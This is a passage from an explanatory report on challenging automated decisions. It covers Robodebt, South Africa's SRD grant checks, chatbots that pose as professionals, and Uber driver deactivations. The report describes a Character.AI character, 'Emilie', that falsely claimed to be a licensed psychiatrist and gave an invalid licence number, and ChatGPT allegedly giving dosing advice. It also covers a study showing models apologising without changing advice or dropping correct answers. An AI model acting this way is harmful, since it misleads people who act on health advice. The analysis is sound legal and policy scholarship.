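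The court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The government did not admit liability. This time, people had to register for compensation by 6 March 2026, though late registrations were accepted until 15 May. About 125,000 people registered, equal to roughly a third of the number from whom the government had wrongfully recovered money. Some people who didn't register may not have wanted to relive the experience, and others may have missed the notice or distrusted another official message about Robodebt.

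The A$475 million averages A$3,800 for each registered claimant before the litigation funder takes its share. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the size of that share is in dispute. Claimants can take a fixed payment, expected between October 2026 and March 2027, or ask for an individual assessment, which can compensate for injury or financial loss. Payments from individual assessments are not expected to start until mid-2028. Refunds needed only the government's records, but full compensation again depends on what each person can prove.

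People who answered Centrelink's notification with their own income information get no compensation if the agency used that information to calculate a debt without averaging. Their debts may have been real, which is a reason to exclude them. But some of them must have gone through the same anxious search for old payslips as everyone else.

### Monthly checks for a South African grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults aged 18 to 59 with little or no income. About eight million people receive it. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) rejects applicants whose monthly income is above R624.

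Twala's (2025) High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* describes two kinds of automated check. SASSA looks for applicants in the databases of the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and the Home Affairs department. It also checks with banks how much money applicants received during the month.

Each check can produce a false result. A database may still list someone as a funded student a year after she left college. A bank check can be wrong about an applicant's means even when every figure is accurate. For example, if an unemployed man's sister sends him R800 for their mother's funeral, SASSA treats the deposit as income and he loses the grant for that month.

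New rules in April 2022 allowed applications only through an online platform and gave the bank check priority if it conflicted with the databases. The legal scholar Gaffley writes that the rules in many cases treated the automated verdicts as definitive. Under the rules, priority for the bank check could have helped an applicant whose only problem was an outdated database entry. But Twala accepted uncontested evidence that SASSA rejected people because their names appeared in a database, without checking whether the entry was correct.

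The grant is therefore an unusual example of an output that binds in practice, because South Africa's regulations themselves removed much of the opportunity to depart from the result. Polish clerks, by contrast, had the power to reject a profile but rarely used it.

Applications fell from more than 15.8 million in March 2022 to just over 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Gaffley attributes the drop in recipients to the new digital process, but the government also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 in April, before raising it to R624 later that year. The approval rate was about 69% in both months, so most of the fall in approvals came from fewer people applying, not from the checks rejecting a larger share. Some people may have stayed away because they could not apply online, and others because their income was now too high.

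A 2021 report by SALDRU, a South African research unit, and a National Treasury team suggested that the checks falsely rejected about 35% of eligible applicants, or 4.5 million of 13 million, partly because the unemployment data were one to two years old. The report predates the 2022 rules, so its figure may not apply to the present system. But the Treasury later defended the checks in court, although its staff had helped write the report.

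### An appeal that admits no new evidence

A rejected applicant has 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal. Regulation 6(c) bars the applicant from submitting any evidence or information that SASSA did not receive with the original application. But the application form did not allow people to upload anything beyond what it asked for, so the man whose sister paid for the funeral could not submit her message either when he applied or when he appealed. The government conceded in court that appeals allowed no further evidence.

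*SASSA SRD Grant Declined?*, a November 2026 guide from Briefly News, says the tribunal examines SASSA's records, bank checks and income databases. Applicants must file a separate appeal for each month they were rejected, and a decision can take 60 to 90 days. Someone excluded for six months because of an outdated record therefore needs six appeals to recover R2,220. Applicants who lose can ask the High Court to review the decision, but this is hardly realistic for someone who qualifies for the grant.

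If the tribunal can only repeat SASSA's original check on unchanged data, its rejection of almost every appeal does not show that SASSA's decisions were correct. Suppose 1,000 rejected applicants appeal and SASSA was wrong about 300 of them. A tribunal that repeats the check will reject all 1,000. If it could instead read bank statements and letters and found 80% of the mistakes, 240 appeals (24%) would succeed, even though SASSA's first decisions were equally accurate in both cases.

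The government's best reply is that applicants can appeal and have outdated information corrected, as its lawyer said at a hearing in August 2026, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. This could help the former student if the student aid scheme removes her from its list before her appeal, but she first has to find out which database is wrong and persuade another agency to fix it. Correcting data would not help the man with the R800 deposit, because his bank record is accurate and he needs someone to consider why he received the money.

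### The High Court's reasons and the government's defence

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, challenged the regulations. On 23 January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala ruled largely in their favour.

Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. Twala found it "absurd" to expect applicants to keep government databases up to date. He found the bank check unfair and unreasonable because it did not account for the purpose of a payment or for applicants who share accounts with relatives. He noted that SASSA itself had called the check a blunt instrument in its reports.

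He also held that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money the person has a legal right to receive, so a gift for a funeral is neither. He declared the regulations authorising the database and bank checks invalid and required SASSA to accept applications at its offices. He also removed the ban on new evidence in appeals by deleting "not" from the rule that applicants "may not" submit it.

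The National Treasury had argued that a grant on this scale needs strong protection against fraud and mistaken payments, and that no other method proves a person's income as reliably as the bank check. It said a wider appeal process could deal with wrongful exclusions, and that the government did not oppose one. Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary but thought the delay between application and appeal would still harm applicants. That concern is particularly strong because people need the grant for food.

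More controversially, he found that the government was using the checks to limit the number of recipients and save money. It had estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for only 10.5 million. The gap gave the government a financial reason to tolerate wrongful rejections, but it is weaker evidence that officials designed the checks to produce them. The Treasury denied any improper purpose. The ban on new evidence was harder to justify as protection against fraud, because SASSA could have checked the documents before relying on them.

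The Department of Social Development, SASSA and the Treasury appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Their lawyers said that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automated processing with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". The Treasury put the cost of the changes the claimants wanted at R93 billion to R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rose. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces* gives a later, lower Treasury estimate of about R74 billion, compared with R36 billion now.

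A person could review only disputed results while software handled the rest. The claimants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, likewise told the court that in-person applications would be an extra option for the minority who could not apply online. The concern about paralysis is reasonable if officials would instead have to review every application by hand.

The cost estimates are mainly relevant to how generous the grant should be. Allowing people to explain deposits would also cost money, because more would qualify, but Brickhill argued that budget limits can never justify arbitrary exclusions. He said that if the government has to reduce the number of recipients, it should openly change who is eligible. That would be fairer, because people could see the rule that excluded them and voters could judge it.

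The judges questioned why people too poor to own a phone could not get help at SASSA's offices, but reserved judgment. By late November 2026 they had still not ruled, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so applicants have been waiting nearly two years for the changes Twala ordered. The government has extended the grant until March 2028.

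### What an appeal can put right

Under Robodebt, the Australian government claimed that people owed money and left them to disprove it, under pressure from debt collectors. The tribunal could ask for evidence of what someone had actually earned each fortnight and reject a debt based only on an average. An appeal could therefore correct an individual result, but the department did not apply the tribunal's reasoning to other people's debts. In South Africa, by contrast, the regulations made the checks hard to challenge successfully, even for an applicant who had proof and was willing to fight.

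In South Africa, an appeal limited to the original information often cannot correct even the individual result. The tribunal is independent, but a careful and sympathetic member who sees only an R800 deposit has the same information the software used, and so no more reason to approve the grant.

Correcting past errors would also be harder in South Africa. Australia's own records showed who had paid and how much, so it could use them to make refunds. SASSA has records of the people it rejected, but not of which rejections were wrong, because it often refused to accept the information that would show this. Twala's orders would change the rules for future applications, but they do not award back payments to people SASSA has already rejected. People who never applied because they had no phone may not appear in its records.

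## Chatbots that present themselves as professionals

In the benefit cases, an agency turned the output into a debt or a refusal. When someone asks a chatbot about a symptom, there is often nobody between the output and the user, who may act on the advice at once. A KFF poll cited in TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI* found that about a third of adults had used AI chatbots for physical or mental health information in the past year.

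No rule requires users to follow a chatbot's medical advice. But someone who can't judge the advice, and would have to wait or pay for a doctor's opinion, may find it much easier to follow than to check.

### Where the appearance of expertise comes from

A chatbot can seem expert because it claims a credential, writes in a professional tone, gives confident details such as an exact dose, or shows its reasoning. In the financial advice experiment described earlier, planner-style wording raised people's ratings even without a label.

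The developer trains the language model. The deployer builds a service on it, writes standing instructions for the model and designs what users see. One company may do both. On role-playing sites, users can also create characters for other people to talk to.

| Signal | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated credentials | Can train the model not to claim a licence | Can ban "doctor" characters or block false claims | Can create or request a "doctor" |
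| Professional tone | Sets the default style | Can specify another style | Can ask for another style |
| Confident detail | Influences how often the model admits uncertainty | Can supply reliable sources and add warnings | Can ask for sources, but may be unable to judge them |
| Displayed reasoning | Trains the model to produce it | Decides whether to show it | Can ask for an explanation |

No one has complete control over what a chatbot character says. Miller and Lennett (2024), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide*, quote the plaintiffs as saying that users' instructions can "guide the output" of a character but cannot guarantee that the model will follow them. The person seeking advice often has the least control, because a stranger may have created the character.

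### The psychiatrist called "Emilie"

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company behind the role-playing site Character.AI. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose public description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

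The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The chatbot, Emilie, mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment and said that assessing him for medication was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, to have practised for seven years and to be registered in the UK. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave a licence number that was not valid for practising medicine in the state.

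The public description doesn't mention Pennsylvania, so the model probably made up the licence number in response to the question. If so, the company would have had to test the character by asking about a licence to catch the false claim, because reading the description would not have revealed it.

By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. That figure doesn't measure how many people believed her, because some were presumably playing along and one person may account for many interactions.

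Character Technologies responds that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. According to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*, the company argues that people who have been told an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. This is a good answer to someone who invented a doctor for a story, but it is less convincing when a user with symptoms asks whether the doctor is really licensed and receives a licence number.

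Pennsylvania may not have to prove reliance, because the state's Medical Practice Act lets it seek a court order against unlicensed practice without showing that anyone was injured. It has asked for a preliminary injunction that would stop chatbots on the site from acting as medical professionals. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now*, a review by the law firm Holland & Knight dated 9 November 2026, calls the case the first of its kind by a state medical board and reports no ruling.

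White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that characters on five other sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when a journalist asked for one. In some cases the journalist had written the description that made the character a doctor, so the test shows that these sites allowed false claims, but not how often ordinary users come across them.

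Other chatbot lawsuits rest on different grounds. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that its chatbot encouraged suicide and exposed minors to sexual content. That month, families also settled five lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health crises. Those lawsuits concerned missing safeguards and emotional dependency, and the settlements did not resolve whether a chatbot may claim to be a doctor.

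### Banning the claim or banning the service

California's law targets the claim to be a health professional. Earlier rules against posing as one explicitly covered only individuals and corporations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since January 2026, extends them to anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses a protected title in its "advertising or functionality."

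The law also prohibits any wording that "indicates or implies that the care, advice, reports, or assessments" come from "a natural person in possession of the appropriate license or certificate". Each health profession's licensing board enforces the law and can seek court orders. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation.

AB 489 does not apply to a chatbot that recommends a drug and dose without using a professional title. It covers only health professions, so it excludes chatbots posing as lawyers or financial planners. It also provides no compensation for people who follow a chatbot's advice.

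Illinois went further in 2025 with its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. Under section 20, companies "may not provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy or psychotherapy services" to the public, including through AI, unless the services are "conducted by an individual who is a licensed professional". A chatbot that provided therapy would break this rule even if it openly identified itself as software.

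The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations and can impose fines of up to $10,000 each, which go to the department, not the user. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". The last exemption makes what a company claims about its product important again, because the company could call it a self-help tool and argue that the act doesn't apply. The act doesn't cover advice about physical illness, law or money.

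The National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* compares the laws of several states:

| Approach to AI psychotherapy | States |
|---|---|
| Prohibits presenting AI as a therapist | Colorado, Tennessee |
| Requires a qualified professional to provide the therapy | Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont |
| Prohibits both the claim and the chatbots themselves | Nevada |
| Allows the chatbots if they disclose that they are AI | Utah |

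Holland & Knight lists Colorado and Tennessee among the states that have banned AI therapy chatbots. According to the National Law Review's more detailed account, both states ban only the claim that a chatbot is a professional, although Colorado will also stop health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy.

A ban on chatbots claiming to be professionals is relatively easy to enforce because the claims appear in the conversation. But a company can comply by removing the professional title without changing the advice. A ban on the service covers the advice too, but it could take help away from people who have no therapist. California's governor vetoed SB 903, a bill of this second kind, on 30 September 2026 because he considered it too broad. The bill's author plans to reintroduce it.

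A New York bill, S7263A, would prevent chatbot operators from disclaiming liability under it by telling users that they are talking to a machine. The bill passed the state Senate in May 2026 and was then awaiting action in the Assembly.

### Medical advice without a medical title

People can treat a chatbot as a doctor even if it never claims to be one. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, is suing OpenAI over advice from ChatGPT. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, he alleges it helped him choose medications, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it.

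At least two other 2026 lawsuits make similar allegations. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor's claim that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine when it designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

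These are allegations, and OpenAI may dispute both the advice and its effects. If they are true, a rule against false titles would have done little for these users, because a detailed dosing schedule adapted to one person's case can imply expertise without any title.

Utah is trying to base a system's authority on its record. In one pilot announced in October 2026, Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne medication. Physicians review every prescription in the first phase. By the last phase they review at least 10%, provided that they and the software agree 95% of the time and the software misses none of the cases it must stop. Such a record is a much better reason to trust a system than a claimed licence. However, if physicians see the software's recommendation before they decide, the 95% measures how often they accept it, which could partly reflect deference.

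### What models do when users disagree

A chatbot's user can at least argue with it, which nobody can do with a credit score. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested how 14 language models respond. They wrote 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. After a model had answered, the researchers sent it one of six types of challenge:

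| What the challenge disputes | Example | Type of question |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the claim is true | "That's completely false." | Facts |
| The evidence for it | "That's baseless." | All |
| The model's competence | "Your reasoning is flawed." | All |
| Agreement with established knowledge | "That contradicts standard interpretations." | Explanations and advice |
| The model's right to advise | "You're not qualified to advise on this." | Advice |
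| Responsibility for harm | "That advice could cause real harm." | Advice |

Each challenge had mild, medium and strong versions, for a total of 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 responses. The models ranged from leading commercial systems such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to small models that run on modest hardware.

A language model labelled each response for whether it kept the original claim, whose authority it relied on, how it treated the user and what support it offered. On a sample of 320 responses, these labels matched a human expert's 82% of the time overall, but only 71% of the time on what happened to the claim. Two human experts also found it hard to tell a softened claim from an unchanged one. The labelling model, Llama 3.3 70B, was one of the 14 under test, although a second model produced the same overall pattern.

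The tested models kept their original claim in 65% of responses, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in 1.5%. In 85% of responses they validated the user, for example with praise or an apology. A third of the responses contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those, or about one in five of all responses, kept the original claim. A user who reads the apology as a correction may follow advice that hasn't changed.

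When challenged about advice, the models referred users to someone else, such as a doctor or lawyer, in 57% of responses about health and 49% about law, compared with 6% for factual questions on all subjects. Alnasser and colleagues analysed only replies to challenges, so a user who never objects may not get the same suggestion.

The wording of a challenge also affected whether a model kept its recommendation. In advice conversations, telling a model that it wasn't qualified made it 6.7 percentage points less likely than average to do so, while attacking its evidence made it 9.4 points more likely. Neither challenge gave the model new information about the user's situation.

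### Giving way and holding firm

When a user disagrees, a model can wrongly abandon a correct answer or keep an incorrect one. Alnasser and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the factual answers in their experiment were initially correct, so a model that abandoned one was usually making a mistake. The smallest DeepSeek model abandoned its claim in 40% of all responses, and GPT-5.2 in 0.8%. Alnasser and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues, in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after being asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell.

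The experiment shows much less about models that wrongly hold firm, because few of the factual answers were wrong and the challenges contained no evidence that would have justified a change. A model that kept its claim in every case would have looked good on the factual questions, but it might also ignore a patient who points out a real allergy.

Making a model less likely to give way when challenged means it withdraws fewer right answers but keeps more wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and users challenge 90 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones. If the model always gives way, it withdraws 90 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and if it never does, it keeps all 140. A model that gave way to 80% of the justified challenges and 10% of the others would withdraw 40 wrong answers and only nine right ones.

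To respond well to a challenge, the model has to judge the reasons behind it. But a user who is right may have none to offer, because people who need expert advice often know too little to argue with it. A patient, for example, may know only that a dose sounds high.

Even a model that responded well to every challenge would not give users a remedy, because they would first have to suspect a mistake. If the model then changes its answer, the change usually affects only that conversation, and the company may never learn of the problem. A corrected answer also can't undo harm that has already happened, such as when a patient has already taken the wrong dose.

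A user who correctly disputes a chatbot's answer can still gain nothing, as a Chinese case shows. According to Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*, someone asked an AI app about university admissions in June 2025 and received an incorrect campus address. The app then insisted that it was right, "promised" to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong and invited the user to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued, but the court dismissed the claim in January 2026. It held that the promise did not bind the company because an AI is not a legal subject and its statements do not express the company's intentions.

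### Who pays when someone follows wrong advice

In November 2022, after the death of a grandmother, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to the law firm Lerners, the reply also linked to a page that contradicted it, which Moffatt did not open. Moffatt bought full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

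In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot's statements accurate. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha explain in *AI chatbots and corporate liability* that the airline had suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and treated the chatbot as part of the website. It also held that a customer could not be expected to know which part of the website was accurate.

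Moffatt had claimed C$880.36 and won C$650.88 in damages. With fees, the total came to C$812.02, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was unusually simple. The tribunal had the chatbot's exact words and could work out Moffatt's loss from the fares, and Air Canada knew its own refund policy. The Hangzhou court dealt with a general-purpose app whose provider could not have checked every answer in advance. It held that such a provider does not guarantee accuracy but must take reasonable measures to improve it and clearly warn users about errors, especially on subjects such as health and law. Both decisions depend on reasonable care, so they conflict less than their results suggest.

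On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, reports that the summaries had linked two publishers to scams, and that Google argued users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google plans to challenge the judgment, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026).

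The publishers in Munich objected to what an AI had written about them, not to advice they had followed. The lawsuits against OpenAI raise a harder problem, because the plaintiffs will probably have to show what would have happened without ChatGPT's advice. Moffatt's loss was roughly the difference between two fares, but the pastor may have to prove that he would otherwise have seen a doctor sooner and that the doctor could have prevented the embolism.

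## Uber's deactivated drivers and the right to contest

When software deactivates an Uber driver's account, the driver can no longer earn anything through the company. Drivers therefore can't ignore the decision the way people can ignore a chatbot's advice when they doubt it.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber nearly €825 million for letting software deactivate drivers without human assessment. Three years earlier, an Amsterdam court had dealt with a harder case, in which Uber said its staff had reviewed the software's findings.

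### From a flag to a lost account

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings of the Dutch data protection authority (AP). Uber's systems monitored how people drove and how customers rated them. If the systems flagged possible fraud, they temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Low customer ratings also led to temporary deactivation, or to permanent deactivation if they persisted.

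Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the suspected frauds included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Whether either was fraud depends on the driver's reasons. Software can record that a route was four kilometres longer than the shortest one, but the driver may know that the police had closed a road. It can also count cancelled trips, but the count alone doesn't show whether the driver meant to complete them.

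Ratings have a different weakness. When a driver has few of them, a few bad ones can lower the average a lot. Suppose a platform deactivates anyone whose average falls below 4.5 out of 5. A new driver with 17 five-star ratings and three one-star ratings averages 4.4 and loses the account, while a driver with 197 five-star ratings and three one-star ratings averages 4.94. The new driver may be worse, or may have met three unreasonable passengers in the first week.

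Uber's notices could make a suspicion look like an established fact. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, which summarises one of the Amsterdam cases, Uber notified drivers that it had deactivated their accounts because it had determined that they had committed fraud. A driver who received this notice might reasonably assume that an investigator had looked at the evidence.

### The Dutch authority's decision

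The case began in 2020, when the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of a group of drivers that eventually numbered 171. The Dutch authority, the AP, took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the AP had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

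The 2026 decision covers events between 2018 and 2022. The AP found that Uber had violated Article 22 of the GDPR, the ban on solely automated decisions that was also at issue in the SCHUFA case. CNIL reports that the finding rested on "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," AP deputy chair Monique Verdier said in the authority's statement, quoted by PPC Land (2026).

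The AP also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. This made the decisions harder to contest. If only software has looked at a case, a driver who knows this can ask for a person to consider it for the first time. But a driver who believes that an investigator has already rejected the innocent explanation may see little point in offering it again.

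Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. According to Sterling, the company called the fine disproportionate, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivation, and that in 2021 it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings. Just Auto reports that Uber also said it had discontinued the policies in question years ago. The AP agrees that the violations have stopped.

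The figure of 126 is a poor measure of how many people the software affected. It covers only one of the five years and one reason for deactivation, so it leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total. Even a short suspension can be costly. A driver who normally earns €150 a day loses €900 in six days, and restoring the account doesn't by itself return that money.

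The appeal may have to settle whether software alone ever permanently deactivated anyone. Reports of Uber's position also differ slightly. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, writes that Uber said it "no longer" permanently deactivated accounts through automated systems alone, which implies that it once did. The difference may only be in the paraphrasing. If Uber proves that software alone never permanently deactivated anyone, the finding about temporary suspensions could still stand, although the fine might be harder to justify.

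The AP calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The maximum fine is 4% of turnover, and Uber's was about 1.85%. None of the money goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action to win them compensation.

### The reviewers in Kraków

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases brought by drivers against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. In one of them, four drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud wanted information about how it had reached its decisions. Uber replied that people had been involved, because a team in Kraków reviewed the software's findings.

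The lower court had accepted this defence, but the appeal court rejected it. According to Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers, the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" on the evidence before the court. The decisions therefore still counted as solely automated. The law firm BDK Advokati explains that a reviewer must have both the authority and the competence to change the decision. One of the four drivers lost, so the court did not treat every deactivation the same way.

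The court expected Uber to show that the review was genuine. That seems fair, because only Uber knows who reviewed each case, what was on the screen and how long they took.

Uber also could not use trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions. Drivers won the case but did not get this information immediately. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

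Another of the cases, also summarised in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, went beyond deactivation to how Uber matched drivers with passengers, set prices and calculated average ratings. The court treated several of these processes as automated decisions too. In 2026, the organisation WIE International brought a collective claim in the Netherlands, arguing that Uber violates Article 22 by using software to set a driver's pay for each trip and choose which drivers are offered the trip.

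That claim will be harder to resolve with human review, because a person can examine a deactivation before it takes effect but can't consider each trip while a passenger waits. If the claim succeeds, drivers may get more from the right to challenge the pricing rule, or a pattern of poor offers over several months, than from a review of one fare.

### The three rights in Article 22(3)

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, a company that relies on the contract or consent exception must provide safeguards, including at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

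A driver accused of taking a detour needs all three rights. Human intervention means somebody at the company opens the file. But a reviewer who sees only the map may confirm that the route was too long, so the driver must also be able to explain that the road was closed and send a photograph of the barrier. The right to contest means the company must then reconsider the decision in light of that explanation and be prepared to reverse it. Without that right, the company could file the driver's message and leave the decision unchanged.

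These safeguards don't legalise an automated decision that none of the exceptions covers, so a company can't make an unlawful deactivation lawful by offering the driver an appeal. This is why it matters that Verdier said a person should have looked at the cases first.

Waiting for a reviewer can be dangerous, for example if a passenger reports an assault. Immediate suspension is easier to defend in such cases, provided that a person reviews it quickly. But a suspected detour may cost a passenger only a few euros, while suspension costs the driver a day's income. In those cases, a platform could usually let the driver keep working until somebody had read the driver's explanation, and refund the passenger if the suspicion proved correct.

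PPC Land reports that in a survey the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

### How to test a review

In a draft published for consultation in March 2025, the AP argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted. They also need the right information, enough competence and enough time to do this well. A regulator can test each of these without guessing what a reviewer was thinking.

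**Information.** An inspector can open old cases and see what the reviewer saw. If the screen showed only a fraud score and a recommended action, the reviewer had no basis for disagreeing. The file should contain the underlying trip data and whatever the driver has said. It should also show how long the driver has been on the platform and how many trips they have made, because Uber (2026) says in its deactivation policy for Colorado that it may consider both, except after serious incidents.

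Training certificates are weak evidence of a reviewer's competence, as the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan showed. A better test is to give reviewers old cases that include some known mistakes. If they approve 28 of 30 wrongful deactivations, the company can't rely on them to protect drivers, whatever their qualifications.

Suppose ten reviewers each spend six hours a day on cases and together close 1,800 cases a day. They have an average of two minutes per case. An inspector can compare this with how long it takes to read a typical file and the driver's reply. A short review can still be genuine if the case is simple, so a low average should lead the inspector to examine individual cases before deciding whether the reviews were genuine.

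**Power to depart.** The authority can check whether reviewers are able to restore an account themselves, without a manager's approval, and what happened to those who often disagreed with the software. It can also count reversals, but a small sample can mislead. If one flag in 20 is wrong and a reviewer catches every mistake, there is still a 36% chance of no reversals in 20 cases. In 200 cases, the chance is about one in 28,000. A long record without reversals therefore means that either the software is extremely accurate or the reviewers aren't catching its mistakes. To find out which, the authority could have independent experts decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the software's flags.

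Futurism describes an American Uber driver named Sawadogo, who had records proving his innocence. One worker said nothing could be done and told him to come back in three days. When he returned, a different worker listened to him and, in about ten minutes, restored the account he had been trying to recover for nine months. The first worker may have lacked the authority to help, or may not have known how or wanted to. Either way, his evidence was the same, and the result depended on which worker he reached. The article adds that deactivated drivers now usually deal with a chatbot before they reach a person.

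### Other rules on human involvement

Other laws divide these protections differently. Some apply only if nobody was meaningfully involved in the decision, while others also cover decisions people make with a system's help.

| Rule | Who is covered | What triggers it | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Anyone subject to a solely automated decision based on contract or consent | A legal or similarly significant effect | Human intervention, a chance to state their view and a right to contest |
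| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Anyone subject to a solely automated decision | A legal or similarly significant effect | The same three rights, plus information about the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People harmed by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems | A legal or similarly significant effect, even if a person decided | An explanation |
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms | Suspension or closure of an account, among other decisions | A human decision, written reasons and a review |
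| California's Proposition 22 | App-based drivers | The company ends the driver's contract | An appeals process |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | People and businesses dealing with federal departments | A decision that a system makes or helps to make | An explanation and information about ways to challenge it |

None of these provisions expressly requires the company or department to suspend its decision while someone contests it. A driver with a strong case can therefore be without income until the case is resolved.

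The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. It lets companies make solely automated decisions more freely, with tighter limits for sensitive information such as health data. But it defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act puts into statute much of what the Amsterdam court had to work out from the facts.

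Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that build high-risk systems, to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires deployers, the companies that use the systems, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Systems used to evaluate workers or end their contracts can count as high-risk. But a fixed rule that deactivates everyone with an average rating below 4.5 may be too simple to count as AI, whereas the GDPR applies regardless of the technology.

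Drivers will also have to wait for these protections. The National Law Review reports that the EU's 2026 Omnibus on AI moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 relies on the same high-risk category, so it will probably be of little use to drivers before December 2027.

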